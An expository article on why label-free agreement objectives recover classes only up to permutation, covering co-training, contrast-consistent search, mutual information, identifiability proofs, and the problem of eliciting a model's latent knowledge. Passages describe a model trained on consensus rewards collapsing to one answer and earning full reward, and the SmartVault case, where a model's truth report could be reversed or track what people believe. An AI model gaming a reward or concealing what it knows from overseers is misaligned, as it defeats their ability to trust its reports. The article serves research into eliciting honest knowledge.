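# Why agreement without labels recovers true labels only up to permutation, and what this means for eliciting a model's latent knowledge

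## What does it mean to recover labels only up to permutation?

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. For a spam filter, someone marks each email in a collection as spam or not spam, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those labels. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. A clustering algorithm, for instance, receives only the emails and groups them by some measure of similarity. It numbers the groups, but the numbers don't identify which group is spam. A cluster's number is arbitrary and has no link to the true labels, as Fränti points out in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* (2026).

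A method recovers labels "up to permutation" when its groups match the true classes but it doesn't determine which class name belongs to which group. A permutation is one way of assigning the names to the groups. Two classes allow two permutations, three allow six, and K allow K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1. This ambiguity is often harmless because a person can look at a few examples from each group, such as emails, and see which is which. It becomes a serious problem when the groups are true and false statements and nobody can check which statements are true.

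### Eight statements in two groups

Suppose a method receives the eight statements below, with no information about which are true, and sorts them into groups A and B.

| Statement | Group | Reading A as "true" | Reading B as "true" | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven is a prime number | A | true | false | true |
| Paris is the capital of France | A | true | false | true |
| Whales are mammals | A | true | false | true |
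| Water contains hydrogen | A | true | false | true |
| Nine is a prime number | B | false | true | false |
| Lyon is the capital of France | B | false | true | false |
| Sharks are mammals | B | false | true | false |
| Table salt contains hydrogen | B | false | true | false |

The sorting is perfect, so someone who takes A to mean "true" scores 100% and someone who takes B to mean "true" scores 0%. Tossing a coin for each statement would score 50% on average, so choosing the wrong group is worse than ignoring the method. The letters don't indicate which group is true, because the true statements may well come out as group B if the method is run again from a different random state.

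An imperfect sorting has the same problem, but less severely. With one statement on the wrong side, one reading gets 7 out of 8 right and the other gets 1 out of 8. In general, if one reading has accuracy a, the other has accuracy 1 − a, so the better the sorting, the less accurate the wrong reading.

The latent label of a statement is its correct class, here true or false, which the method is not given. The partition is the grouping of statements, without names for the groups. With two classes, the orientation is the choice of which group to call true. Permutation ambiguity means that the names of K classes can be assigned to the groups in K! ways, all of which score equally well without labels. An anchor is any outside information that fixes the names. In this example one labelled statement is enough, because anyone who knows that whales are mammals can name both groups.

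A perfect partition leaves out little information compared with the labels of a large dataset. If four of the eight statements are true, there are 70 ways to choose which four. The perfect partition narrows these to 2, so one bit is missing. One bit would still be missing with a million statements. Ten classes, such as the handwritten digits, can be named in 3,628,800 ways, so just under 22 bits are missing. But with two classes, getting the one bit wrong reverses every answer. With three classes of equal size, swapping two names leaves a third of the examples correct, and rotating all three leaves none. Averaged over all K! namings, accuracy is 1/K however good the partition, the same as random guessing.

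### Views and agreement

A method without labels can learn from the fact that the same example often comes in more than one form. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, called these forms "views" and took web pages as their main case. To decide whether a page is a faculty member's home page, a program can look at the words on the page and the words in links to it. "Research interests" on the page is a weak clue, and so is "my advisor" in a link. Different people usually write the page and the links, so if the words in one help predict the words in the other, it is probably because both depend on the kind of page it is.

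This suggests training two classifiers, one per view, and rewarding them when their predictions match. Such a reward is an agreement objective, a training score computed without labels that favours predictions from different views for being consistent or mutually informative. Blum and Mitchell started the process with a small set of labelled pages, which determined which class was called positive. In a footnote, they also worked out that, under a strong independence assumption about the views, only four labellings would never bring the two views into conflict: the correct labelling, its exact reverse, and the two trivial ones in which every page is positive or every page is negative. Requiring both classes to occur rules out the trivial labellings but leaves both the correct one and its reverse.

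A statement and its negation form another pair of views. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) answers a yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No" to make a contrast pair, of which exactly one member is true. Agreement here means opposite verdicts, since a classifier that judges "Is seven a prime number? Yes" to be true should judge "Is seven a prime number? No" to be false. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), rewards verdicts that are opposite and confident. A classifier that gets every question wrong can meet this requirement as well as one that gets every question right.

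### How researchers score a partition

To test a label-free method, researchers usually take a dataset with known labels, hide the labels during training, and bring them back for the evaluation. Plain accuracy would then be a poor measure, because a perfect partition could score zero through an accident of numbering. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, note that without any labels one can learn the true classes only up to permutation, and they define the error accordingly:

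Err(G) = min over π of P( π(G(x)) ≠ G\*(x) )

Here x is an example drawn at random, G(x) is the number of the group the method puts it in, and G\*(x) is its latent label. The permutation π is a one-to-one rule that turns group numbers into class names. P(…) is the probability that the resulting name is wrong, and the minimum is taken over all permutations. For the eight statements, the two permutations give errors of 0 and 1, so the permutation-invariant error is 0.

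Even with many classes, an algorithm can find the best permutation without trying them all. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026), a paper on generative models, describes the procedure for 2,048 samples. K-means, which gathers points around K centres, first assigns each sample to a group. A K-by-K table then records how many samples in each group have each true label. Finally, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, finds the one-to-one match between groups and labels that covers the most samples. The share of samples covered is the clustering accuracy. Fränti gives the running time of the pairing step as proportional to K³, so ten classes need on the order of a thousand steps instead of 3.6 million trials.

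Some measures don't depend on what the groups are called. The Rand index is the fraction of pairs of examples for which the partition and the true classes agree on whether the two belong together. The eight statements form 28 pairs, 12 of the same kind and 16 of different kinds, and the partition is right on all 28 whichever group is called "true". Fränti advises against raw Rand scores because they are high for almost any reasonable clustering. The adjusted Rand index, which corrects for chance, and normalized mutual information are more common. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* reports both alongside clustering accuracy, as a check that doesn't require matching groups to classes.

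When reading published results, it is easy to overlook that the matching step uses the true labels. The score therefore measures how accurate the partition is for someone who already knows which class is which. A user with only unlabelled data cannot do the matching, so for them a two-class result of 90% means either 90% or 10%. Burns and colleagues openly follow this convention, reporting the higher of the two possible accuracies on a test set.

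Taking the better of two readings also means that a two-class score can't fall below 50%, and on small samples random labels average well above that. Someone who labelled the eight statements by tossing coins and kept the better reading would average about 64%. With 400 test examples, the number Burns and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the average would be about 52%.

### Activations and probes

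A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a series of steps that transform activations into an output.

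A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without changing what they measure. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. With a good truth probe, true statements lie towards one end of that direction and false statements towards the other.

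With labels, such directions are not hard to find. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on layer 12 activations from Llama-3-8B, a small open model. After some preprocessing, the classifier distinguished true statements from false ones in a test set with 94% accuracy. This shows that the activations contain information about truth in a simple form, but not that the model relies on it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, and Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that probes detect correlations, which need not be causal.

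Without labels, a method may find the same direction and still leave open which end is "true". Reversing the sign of every weight and of the threshold swaps the two verdicts but leaves the boundary unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls this the sign ambiguity and resolves it with labels, reversing any probe whose AUROC on a labelled validation set is below 0.5. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so reversing the probe turns 0.2 into 0.8.) The research group EleutherAI also used labelled examples for this in a follow-up to CCS. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues still choose whichever direction of an unsupervised probe has the higher AUROC.

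### Why do without labels?

Labels solve the problem easily, but for some questions people may be unable to supply correct ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, in which an AI guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted picture looks good. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense have registered the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information it has, such as the fact of the tampering, when people cannot check the answer.

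Labels fail here because the labelers see only the video. They can label simple break-ins correctly, but with a sophisticated one they would often mark "the diamond is safe" as true when it is false. A model trained on such labels may learn to reproduce the labelers' judgement, including their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, says the core difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

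People's labels are already unreliable on at least one task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), five human annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picked the one they thought was the man's. They were right 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for training, which is close to guessing. A language model reached about 80% with a method that uses no labels, as good as with the true labels. Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out a model's knowledge or skill without labels from outside.

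The blog posts came with a record of who wrote them, so the researchers could verify the 80%. There may be no such record in the applications that motivate the work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, warn that a failure there could go unnoticed until it does catastrophic damage. Their warning covers several kinds of failure, but a wrong orientation would be among the hardest to notice, because a reversed probe is as consistent and confident as a correct one. In the SmartVault, it would report that the camera was sound exactly when someone had tampered with it.

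## Why can an agreement objective not tell a labelling from a relabelled copy?

The training score is the same for a labelling and for every renamed copy of it. The unlabelled examples would also look the same whichever naming were correct. A researcher can fix either problem without fixing the other, so each needs its own proof.

### Renamed copies get the same score

Let f be a classifier that gives each example a number from 1 to K, and let J(f) be its training score. For a permutation π of these numbers, the relabelled classifier π∘f applies f and then π. If f puts whales in group 1 and sharks in group 2, and π swaps 1 and 2, then π∘f puts whales in group 2 and sharks in group 1.

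The score is symmetric if J(π∘f) = J(f) for every classifier f and every permutation π. Suppose that J is symmetric and that f\* has the highest possible score. Then for any other classifier g,

J(π∘f\*) = J(f\*) ≥ J(g),

which means that π∘f\* has the highest score too. If f\* uses all K numbers, its K! renamed copies are all different, so the best classifiers come in sets of K!. The proof assumes only that training could have produced the renamed copies. That is true of a neural network with one output per class, because exchanging the weights of two outputs exchanges two names.

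Statisticians know this problem from mixture models, which describe data as coming from several groups, each with its own distribution. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (Green, 2017) recounts how Karl Pearson fitted two bell curves to measurements of shore crabs in 1894. The fit has five numbers: a mean and a spread for each curve, and the share of crabs under the first. Swapping the two curves, along with their shares, gives the same overall distribution, so both versions fit the measurements equally well. *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) notes that with K groups, the likelihood (the probability of the data under the model) has K! symmetric areas.

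Green doesn't regard this as a real failure to identify the model. He sees the numbering as an artefact of notation, and thinks statisticians should estimate the overall distribution and ignore the numbers. That works for many purposes, but not when people want to know which group has a meaningful name such as "true". Green himself adds that nobody can expect a meaningful name to end up on the right estimated group automatically.

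A longer search can't distinguish the copies, because they have the same score wherever the search starts. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, showed this on a related problem, matching the colours in one set of similarity judgements to those in another using only the similarities. When nine hues are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating the circle leaves every distance unchanged, so a rotated match scores as well as the correct one. Xu and Kanan raised the number of restarts from 5 to 320, but the average displacement of the matched colours fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. Adding more hues to the circle, up to 72, didn't help either. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, the search found the correct match at every number of restarts.

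### The unlabelled data are the same too

The second proof doesn't depend on the score. Let X be an example and Y its latent label, and imagine two worlds that contain the same examples. In one world the correct label is Y, and in the other it is π(Y). The probability of meeting a particular example x is

P(X = x) = Σ P(X = x, Y = y) = Σ P(X = x, π(Y) = π(y)),

where both sums run over all K classes y. Renaming the classes only changes the order of the terms, so every unlabelled dataset is equally probable in the two worlds. An algorithm that receives only the dataset, and perhaps some random numbers, must therefore produce each possible classifier with the same probability in both. A classifier with the right names in one world has the wrong ones in the other.

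Having several views doesn't change this. X can stand for a pair of views, and any agreement between them is then a property of the unlabelled data, which is the same in both worlds. Even conditional independence, the assumption that one view gives no further information about the other once the latent label is known, holds in both worlds or in neither, because knowing π(Y) is equivalent to knowing Y. In *Water from Two Rocks*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give the equations that connect the latent label to the joint distribution of two views, and note that any permutation of a solution is also a solution. *Bayesian Community Detection* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for networks, where the links between nodes can at best reveal which nodes belong together.

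This proof covers every algorithm, including those whose score isn't symmetric. For example, the rule "call the larger group true" picks the same group in both worlds, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. The rule is justified only if we already know that true statements are more common.

An algorithm that treats all class names alike produces each renamed copy as often as the original. A network that starts from random weights and is trained on a symmetric score usually behaves this way, because every output is equally likely to end up with a given group.

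### Why the average accuracy is 1/K

If an example is in group g and its correct class is y, a naming gets it right when it gives group g the name y. The other K − 1 names can then be assigned to the other K − 1 groups in (K − 1)! ways, so the share of all K! namings that get the example right is (K − 1)!/K! = 1/K. This is true for every example, so accuracy on the whole dataset, averaged over all namings, is also 1/K, however well or badly the groups match the classes.

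In the earlier case of three equal classes, the six possible namings (one correct, three swaps and two rotations) have an average accuracy of 33%. With handwritten digits, which have ten classes, a random naming gets one class right on average, and about 37% of namings get none right.

An algorithm that treats all class names alike therefore has an expected accuracy of 1/K. An algorithm that always favours certain names can do better in some worlds, but its accuracy still averages 1/K over the K! worlds that share the same unlabelled data.

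### Agreement and mutual information in numbers

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label the same statements from different views. Each labels half of the statements "true". They agree on "true" for 40% of the statements and on "false" for another 40%, and they disagree on the remaining 20%.

Agreement is the share of statements on which the verdicts match, here 0.8. Mutual information measures how much one verdict reveals about the other:

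I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The sum runs over the four combinations of verdicts. Since each classifier outputs "true" half the time, P(a)P(b) is always 0.25, and the result is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.278 bits.

| Case | Both "true" | Only A "true" | Only B "true" | Both "false" | Agreement | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.278 |
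| Both classifiers renamed | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.278 |
| Only B renamed | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.278 |
| Both always say "true" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Renaming both classifiers' labels in the same way changes neither score. Renaming only B's labels lowers agreement to 0.2 but leaves mutual information at 0.278, because a verdict that is usually the opposite of another is as informative about it as one that usually matches. With K classes, K! renamings therefore leave plain agreement unchanged, while K! × K! leave mutual information unchanged, because each view can be renamed separately. That is 2 and 4 renamings for two classes, and about 3.6 million and 13 trillion for ten.

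The scores also can't distinguish a labelling from its relabelled copy when the split between "true" and "false" is uneven. If the four probabilities were 0.50, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30, swapping the two labels in both classifiers would reduce the share of "true" verdicts from 60% to 40%. That difference is visible in the output, but agreement would stay at 0.8 and mutual information at about 0.256 bits, because neither score depends on which class is larger.

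Some methods based on mutual information do require the two views to use the same class names. Kong and Schoenebeck's score multiplies the probabilities that the two predictors give to the same class, divides by how common the class is, and adds up the results. With equally common classes, forecasts of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) give (0.42 + 0.12)/0.5 = 1.08. Reversing one forecast gives 0.92, but reversing both gives 1.08 again. The score rules out renaming the classes differently in each view, but still allows the same renaming in both. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, under some further conditions, this joint renaming is the only ambiguity left.

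### Two constant predictors agree perfectly

The last row of the table shows a different problem. Two classifiers that call every statement true agree on 100% of statements, while the two informative ones agree on 80%, so training for agreement alone would favour the useless pair. Kong and Schoenebeck call this the "naive agreement" issue. In their example, one predictor uses facts about a startup and the other uses a survey of investors. They agree perfectly if both always forecast success.

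Language models can fail in the same way. Some training methods have a model answer each question several times and reward the answers that match the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that long training of this kind could make the reward rise suddenly while accuracy on test questions collapsed. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

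Mutual information is one remedy. Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, trained a network to give an image and an altered copy of it, for example a flipped one, informative and matching classes. They explain why a constant answer fails by splitting mutual information into two parts:

I(z; z′) = H(z) − H(z | z′)

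Here z and z′ are the classes of the two images. H(z) is the entropy of z, which is largest when the network uses all classes equally often. H(z | z′) is the uncertainty about z that remains once z′ is known. For each of the two classifiers in the table, the difference between these quantities is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A constant classifier's output has no uncertainty, so it scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Other methods add a balance term directly. *Deep clustering* (2018) notes that rewarding confident predictions alone gives degenerate solutions, and that also rewarding high entropy in the overall use of labels avoids them by favouring balanced groups. *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views* (2021) adds a similar term to keep all examples from falling into one cluster. Wei and colleagues instead require the smallest class to be larger than a fixed multiple of the share of examples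 on which the classifier is inconsistent. This rules out a constant classifier, which is never inconsistent but leaves at least one class empty, so both quantities are zero.

None of these remedies removes the permutation ambiguity. Entropy is a sum over the classes, so renaming them only reorders the terms. Renaming the classes also doesn't change the size of the smallest one. Adding a symmetric term to a symmetric score gives another symmetric score, so the first proof still applies. The method of Ji and colleagues reached 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, but only after they used the true labels to match clusters to digits.

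A recent result on language models shows a similar limit. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) added a bonus for rare answers to majority-vote training on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps, a suitable bonus had reduced the share of tracked problems that collapsed onto a single answer from between 66% and 79% to at most 2%. It also raised the chance of finding a correct answer among 32 attempts from 56% to 71%, but lowered the chance that a single attempt was right from 48% to 37%.

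Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in a simplified model of training on one question, any bonus that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. A wrong answer that starts as the most probable therefore remains so. In a real model, questions share parameters, so training on one can change which answer is most probable on another, but nothing about this favours the correct answer.

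### What it takes to escape

A method can do better than 1/K only if the objective, the data or the method itself distinguishes between the class names. If none of them does, all K! namings come out equally often. If one does, it still cannot separate namings related by a permutation that leaves it unchanged. Suppose a researcher knows that three classes make up 50%, 25% and 25% of the data. This identifies the largest class, but the names of the two smaller ones can still be swapped, so two of the six namings remain. With two classes, knowing the shares is enough to identify both if they are 60% and 40%, but doesn't help if they are equal.

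A few labelled examples can distinguish a labelling from its relabelled copy, as can a logical constraint such as the rule that "P and Q" is true only when both parts are. Relations among the class names can also distinguish them. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) assigns class names to clusters of images without image-name pairs, by comparing the distances between clusters with the distances between names. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "truck", the clusters should show the same pattern. The method found useful matches even though about 15% of the images were in the wrong clusters. But it couldn't determine which side of a truth probe means "true", because two classes have only one distance between them, and swapping their names doesn't change it.

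A difference between the names is enough for a method to choose one, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is correct. Random starting weights determine the naming in any single training run, and a language model's initial majority determines which answer leads. A method can be reliably right only if it uses a difference connected to the true labels, and unlabelled examples alone aren't enough to establish whether such a connection exists.

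## When is the permutation the only thing left open?

A symmetric score always leaves K! namings tied. It may also leave other labellings tied, including some that group the examples wrongly, and then even naming the groups correctly would give wrong answers. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, meaning whether the exact distribution of the observable data determines the hidden classes. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, count a model as identifiable when that distribution determines everything except the names, a freedom they call "label swapping". Whether a model is identifiable in this sense depends on how the views relate to the latent label.

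### Co-training and connected examples

In the simplest case, which Blum and Mitchell studied, each view is enough to classify an example perfectly. We can draw a point for every possible page text and every possible link text, and a line between two points whenever some web page combines them. Two pages with the same text must belong to the same class, and so must two pages with the same link text. All the points in a connected part therefore get the same label, but separate parts can get different labels. With two classes and k separate parts, there are 2^k labellings on which the views always agree.

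Conditional independence reduces the number of parts to two. Within a class, any page text can then occur with any link text, so all the positive pages are connected, as are all the negative ones. This leaves only the four labellings mentioned earlier. If physicists' and historians' home pages instead never share a text or a link phrase, and the other pages also fall into two unconnected parts, there are 16 possible labellings, of which 14 use both classes. These 14 come from seven ways of dividing the pages into two groups, each with two ways to name the groups. Only one of the seven separates faculty pages from the rest.

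Connecting the examples can take only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Suppose there are N page texts and N link texts, half of each positive, and all N²/2 permitted combinations are equally likely. Blum and Mitchell show that on the order of N log N unlabelled examples are then enough to leave just two parts. For N = 1,000, that means several thousand examples out of 500,000 combinations.

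To name the classes, Blum and Mitchell start from a clue that need only be slightly better than chance, such as the word "handouts" as a sign of a course home page. The clue provides rough labels for training a classifier on the link text. Because of conditional independence, the errors in these labels are unrelated to the link text within each class, so an algorithm that tolerates random noise can still learn the correct classifier.

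Blum and Mitchell tested a practical version on 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, of which 22% were course home pages. They started with 12 labelled pages and trained one classifier on page text and another on link text. In each of 30 rounds, both classifiers labelled the pages they were most confident about and added them to a shared training set. The combined classifier had an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone.

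### Classes held together by neighbours

Wei and colleagues also rely on connections between examples, but they don't need independent views. Their second view is an altered copy of the first, such as a slightly changed image, so the two are highly correlated. They call two examples neighbours if altering each in an allowed way can produce the same result.

Their first assumption, expansion, is that no part of a true class is cut off from the rest. For every set V that makes up at most half of class i,

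P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}, with c > 1.

Here P_i(V) is the share of class i that lies in V, and N(V) is V together with all its neighbours. If c = 3, a set containing 20% of the class has a neighbourhood that covers at least 60% of it. The other assumption, separation, is that at most a small fraction μ of examples have an allowed alteration whose true class is different.

The method then looks for the classifier that is least often inconsistent between an example and its alterations, subject to the minimum class size described earlier. Wei and colleagues prove that if the smallest true class makes up more than max{2/(c − 1), 2} · μ of the data, the permutation-invariant error satisfies

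Err ≤ max{c/(c − 1), 2} · μ.

With c = 3 and μ = 0.01, the first term in the braces is 1.5, so the maximum is 2 and the error is at most 2%, up to permutation. The smallest class must also exceed 2% of the data. With the same μ and c = 1.5, a value Wei and colleagues derive for a mixture of Gaussians, the error bound is 3%. At c = 1.1 it is 11%, because weakly connected classes are easier to split in the wrong place.

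The reason is easiest to see for a classifier that is always consistent. Suppose it splits a true class between labels, and let V be a part with a single label that contains at most half of the class. Neighbours share an altered copy, so they get the same label, which means V already contains all its neighbours within the class. But expansion makes V's neighbourhood larger than V, which is a contradiction. Each true class therefore gets a single label. Since all K labels are in use, no two classes share one, and the only open question is which label goes with which class. The full proof extends this argument to classifiers with a few inconsistencies.

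It is hard to check whether real data expand, because examples in a training set usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues instead searched the images that a generative model could produce, and found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. This supports the assumption for generated pictures, but says little about statements. If true statements about geography and arithmetic formed two unconnected groups, expansion would fail and partitions by topic could score as well as the partition by truth. (Wei and colleagues also bound the ordinary error, without a permutation, for training that starts from a classifier built with labels.)

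### Kong and Schoenebeck's theorem

A view often gives only partial information about the class. In Kong and Schoenebeck's startup example, neither a company's features nor a survey of investors is enough to tell whether the company will succeed. The best possible predictor for a view is then the Bayesian posterior predictor, which outputs the correct probability of each class given that view.

Unlabelled data reveal how much more often two observations occur together than they would by coincidence:

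L(x_A, x_B) = P(x_A, x_B) / (P(x_A) P(x_B))

If the views are conditionally independent given the latent label Y, this ratio also equals

L(x_A, x_B) = Σ P(Y = y | x_A) P(Y = y | x_B) / P(Y = y),

where the sum runs over the classes y. The right-hand side is the agreement score from the previous section. Correct predictors therefore have an agreement score S equal to L for every pair of observations.

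Kong and Schoenebeck's training objective, the f-mutual information gain, rewards predictors for achieving this equality. It uses a convex function f with f(1) = 0, its derivative f′, and its conjugate f\*(u), the largest value of tu − f(t) over all t:

Gain = average of f′(S) for the same example − average of f\*(f′(S)) for different examples

For f(t) = t ln t, the first average is taken over 1 + ln S and the second over S. Subtracting the second average penalises predictors that agree regardless of the example. With two equally common classes, a pair of predictors that always forecasts "true" with certainty has S = 2 everywhere, so its gain is 1 + ln 2 − 2 ≈ −0.31. A pair that always forecasts 50% has a gain of 0.

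The first part of the theorem is that, under conditional independence, the Bayesian posterior predictors achieve the highest expected gain, which equals the f-mutual information between the views. If a pair of observations earns reward u and occurs L times as often within an example as across different examples, it contributes P(x_A)P(x_B) × (L·u − f\*(u)) to the gain. By the definition of f\*, L·u − f\*(u) can't exceed f(L), and it equals f(L) when u = f′(L). Correct predictors have S = L, so they reach this limit for every pair.

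The other part concerns uniqueness. If f is differentiable and f′ is invertible, any predictors with the highest gain must also have S = L everywhere. They must therefore solve the equations

Σ a_y(x_A) b_y(x_B) / r_y = L(x_A, x_B) for all x_A and x_B,

where a and b are the two forecasts and r_y is the share of class y. Kong and Schoenebeck call the joint distribution of the views and the label "well-defined" if any two solutions are permuted versions of each other. When this condition also holds, every maximiser forecasts Y under some permutation of its names.

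Assuming well-definedness comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how often the condition holds. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that it is likely to hold when the views have many possible values and there are few classes, because the equations then far outnumber the unknowns. But many of these equations can be redundant, as they are with two classes.

### Two views can leave more than the names open

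Suppose that half of a set of statements are true, and that two views each give a yes-or-no verdict. View A is right with probability a and view B with probability b, whether the statement is true or false. Given the latent label, their errors are independent. The verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 0.8 means that

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 0.8, or (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.6.

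This is one equation with two unknowns. Some of its solutions are:

| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | When A and B disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | A is always right |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | A is right 56% of the time |
| 0.887 | 0.887 | Each is right half the time |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | B is always right |

All four rows predict the same frequencies for the four combinations of verdicts, matching those of the two informative classifiers in the previous section. They therefore have the same gain, and we can't tell them apart with more data or better training. Each row also has a reversed copy, with accuracies such as 0.113 and 0.113. But the first and last rows differ by more than a swap of labels, because they give different answers for the 20% of statements on which the views disagree.

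Kong and Schoenebeck describe the same problem in learning from noisy labels. View A is an example's features, and view B is a noisy copy of its true label. The goal is to predict the true label, but the noisy label can also serve as Y. Once B is known, A gives no further information about B, so conditional independence holds trivially. A predictor of the noisy label therefore scores as well as a predictor of the true one. If the noisy labels were people's judgements about the SmartVault videos, a system that predicts what people will believe would score as well as one that reports whether the diamond is safe.

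According to Kong and Schoenebeck, ruling out such rivals takes side information, for example a restricted set of candidate predictors that contains only the desired one. They note that the noisy label ceases to be a rival if B has many more possible values than Y. That removes one alternative, but others can remain. With two classes, let t_A and t_B be the probabilities of "true" given each view, and r the overall share of true statements. The equations then become

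(t_A − r)(t_B − r) = r(1 − r)(L − 1).

If we multiply every t_A − r by 1.1 and divide every t_B − r by 1.1, their product stays the same. The only limit on this rescaling is that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. When r may vary as well, the solution is unique up to permutation only if each view has some values that occur only with true statements and others that occur only with false ones. A view that always leaves some doubt doesn't meet this condition, however many possible values it has. As Allman and colleagues recount, the mathematician Joseph Kruskal had already pointed out that two-way tables have no unique decomposition when there are two or more classes.

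The choice of f can create further ties. For f(t) = |t − 1|, which isn't differentiable at 1, the score depends only on whether S is above or below 1. In the example, forecasts that put 60% on each verdict then get the same score as forecasts that put 88.7% on it.

### What a third view adds

Now add a third yes-or-no view whose errors are also independent given the label. Write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1, and let c₁₂ be the average product of the first two verdicts. This correlation is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, so

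c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1),

and likewise for c₁₃ and c₂₃. Multiplying the two correlations that involve view 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other accuracies:

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

If all three correlations are 0.36, the right-hand side is also 0.36, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.6 or −0.6 and the accuracy a₁ is 0.8 or 0.2. Positively correlated views have accuracies on the same side of 50%, so choosing the accuracy of one view determines the other two. The third view therefore reduces the continuous range of solutions to two. Either all three views are right 80% of the time, or all three are right 20% of the time.

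The formula also works when the views differ in quality. Correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 give (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the three accuracies are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The formula fails if one view is no better than a coin toss, because that view's correlations are then zero and in effect only two views remain. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) bases algorithms for larger sets of classifiers on the same pattern, in which the covariance between any two classifiers is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier.

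### Raters without an answer key

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone probed language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each rater makes mistakes when nobody knows a patient's true condition. Their model gives every rater a separate table of error rates, so a rater may confuse some classes more than others. It assumes that raters err independently once the true class is known. The probability of one patient's ratings is then

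P(ratings) = Σ p_k × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …,

where p_k is the share of class k and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that rater j answers y_j when the true class is k. The guide to the statistical software Stan uses this formula to fit the model. As before, renaming the classes leaves the sum unchanged.

Dawid and Skene start with rough class probabilities for each patient and then repeat two steps, a procedure they call slow but sure. First, they use the probabilities to estimate the class shares and every rater's error rates. Then they use these estimates to recalculate the probabilities, giving more weight to reliable raters.

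Two classes require at least three raters, because with fewer there are more unknowns than independent frequencies in the data. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each rater, plus the prevalence of the disease, all unknown. With one rater, there are three unknowns and one independent frequency. With two, there are five unknowns and three frequencies, and with three, there are seven of each.

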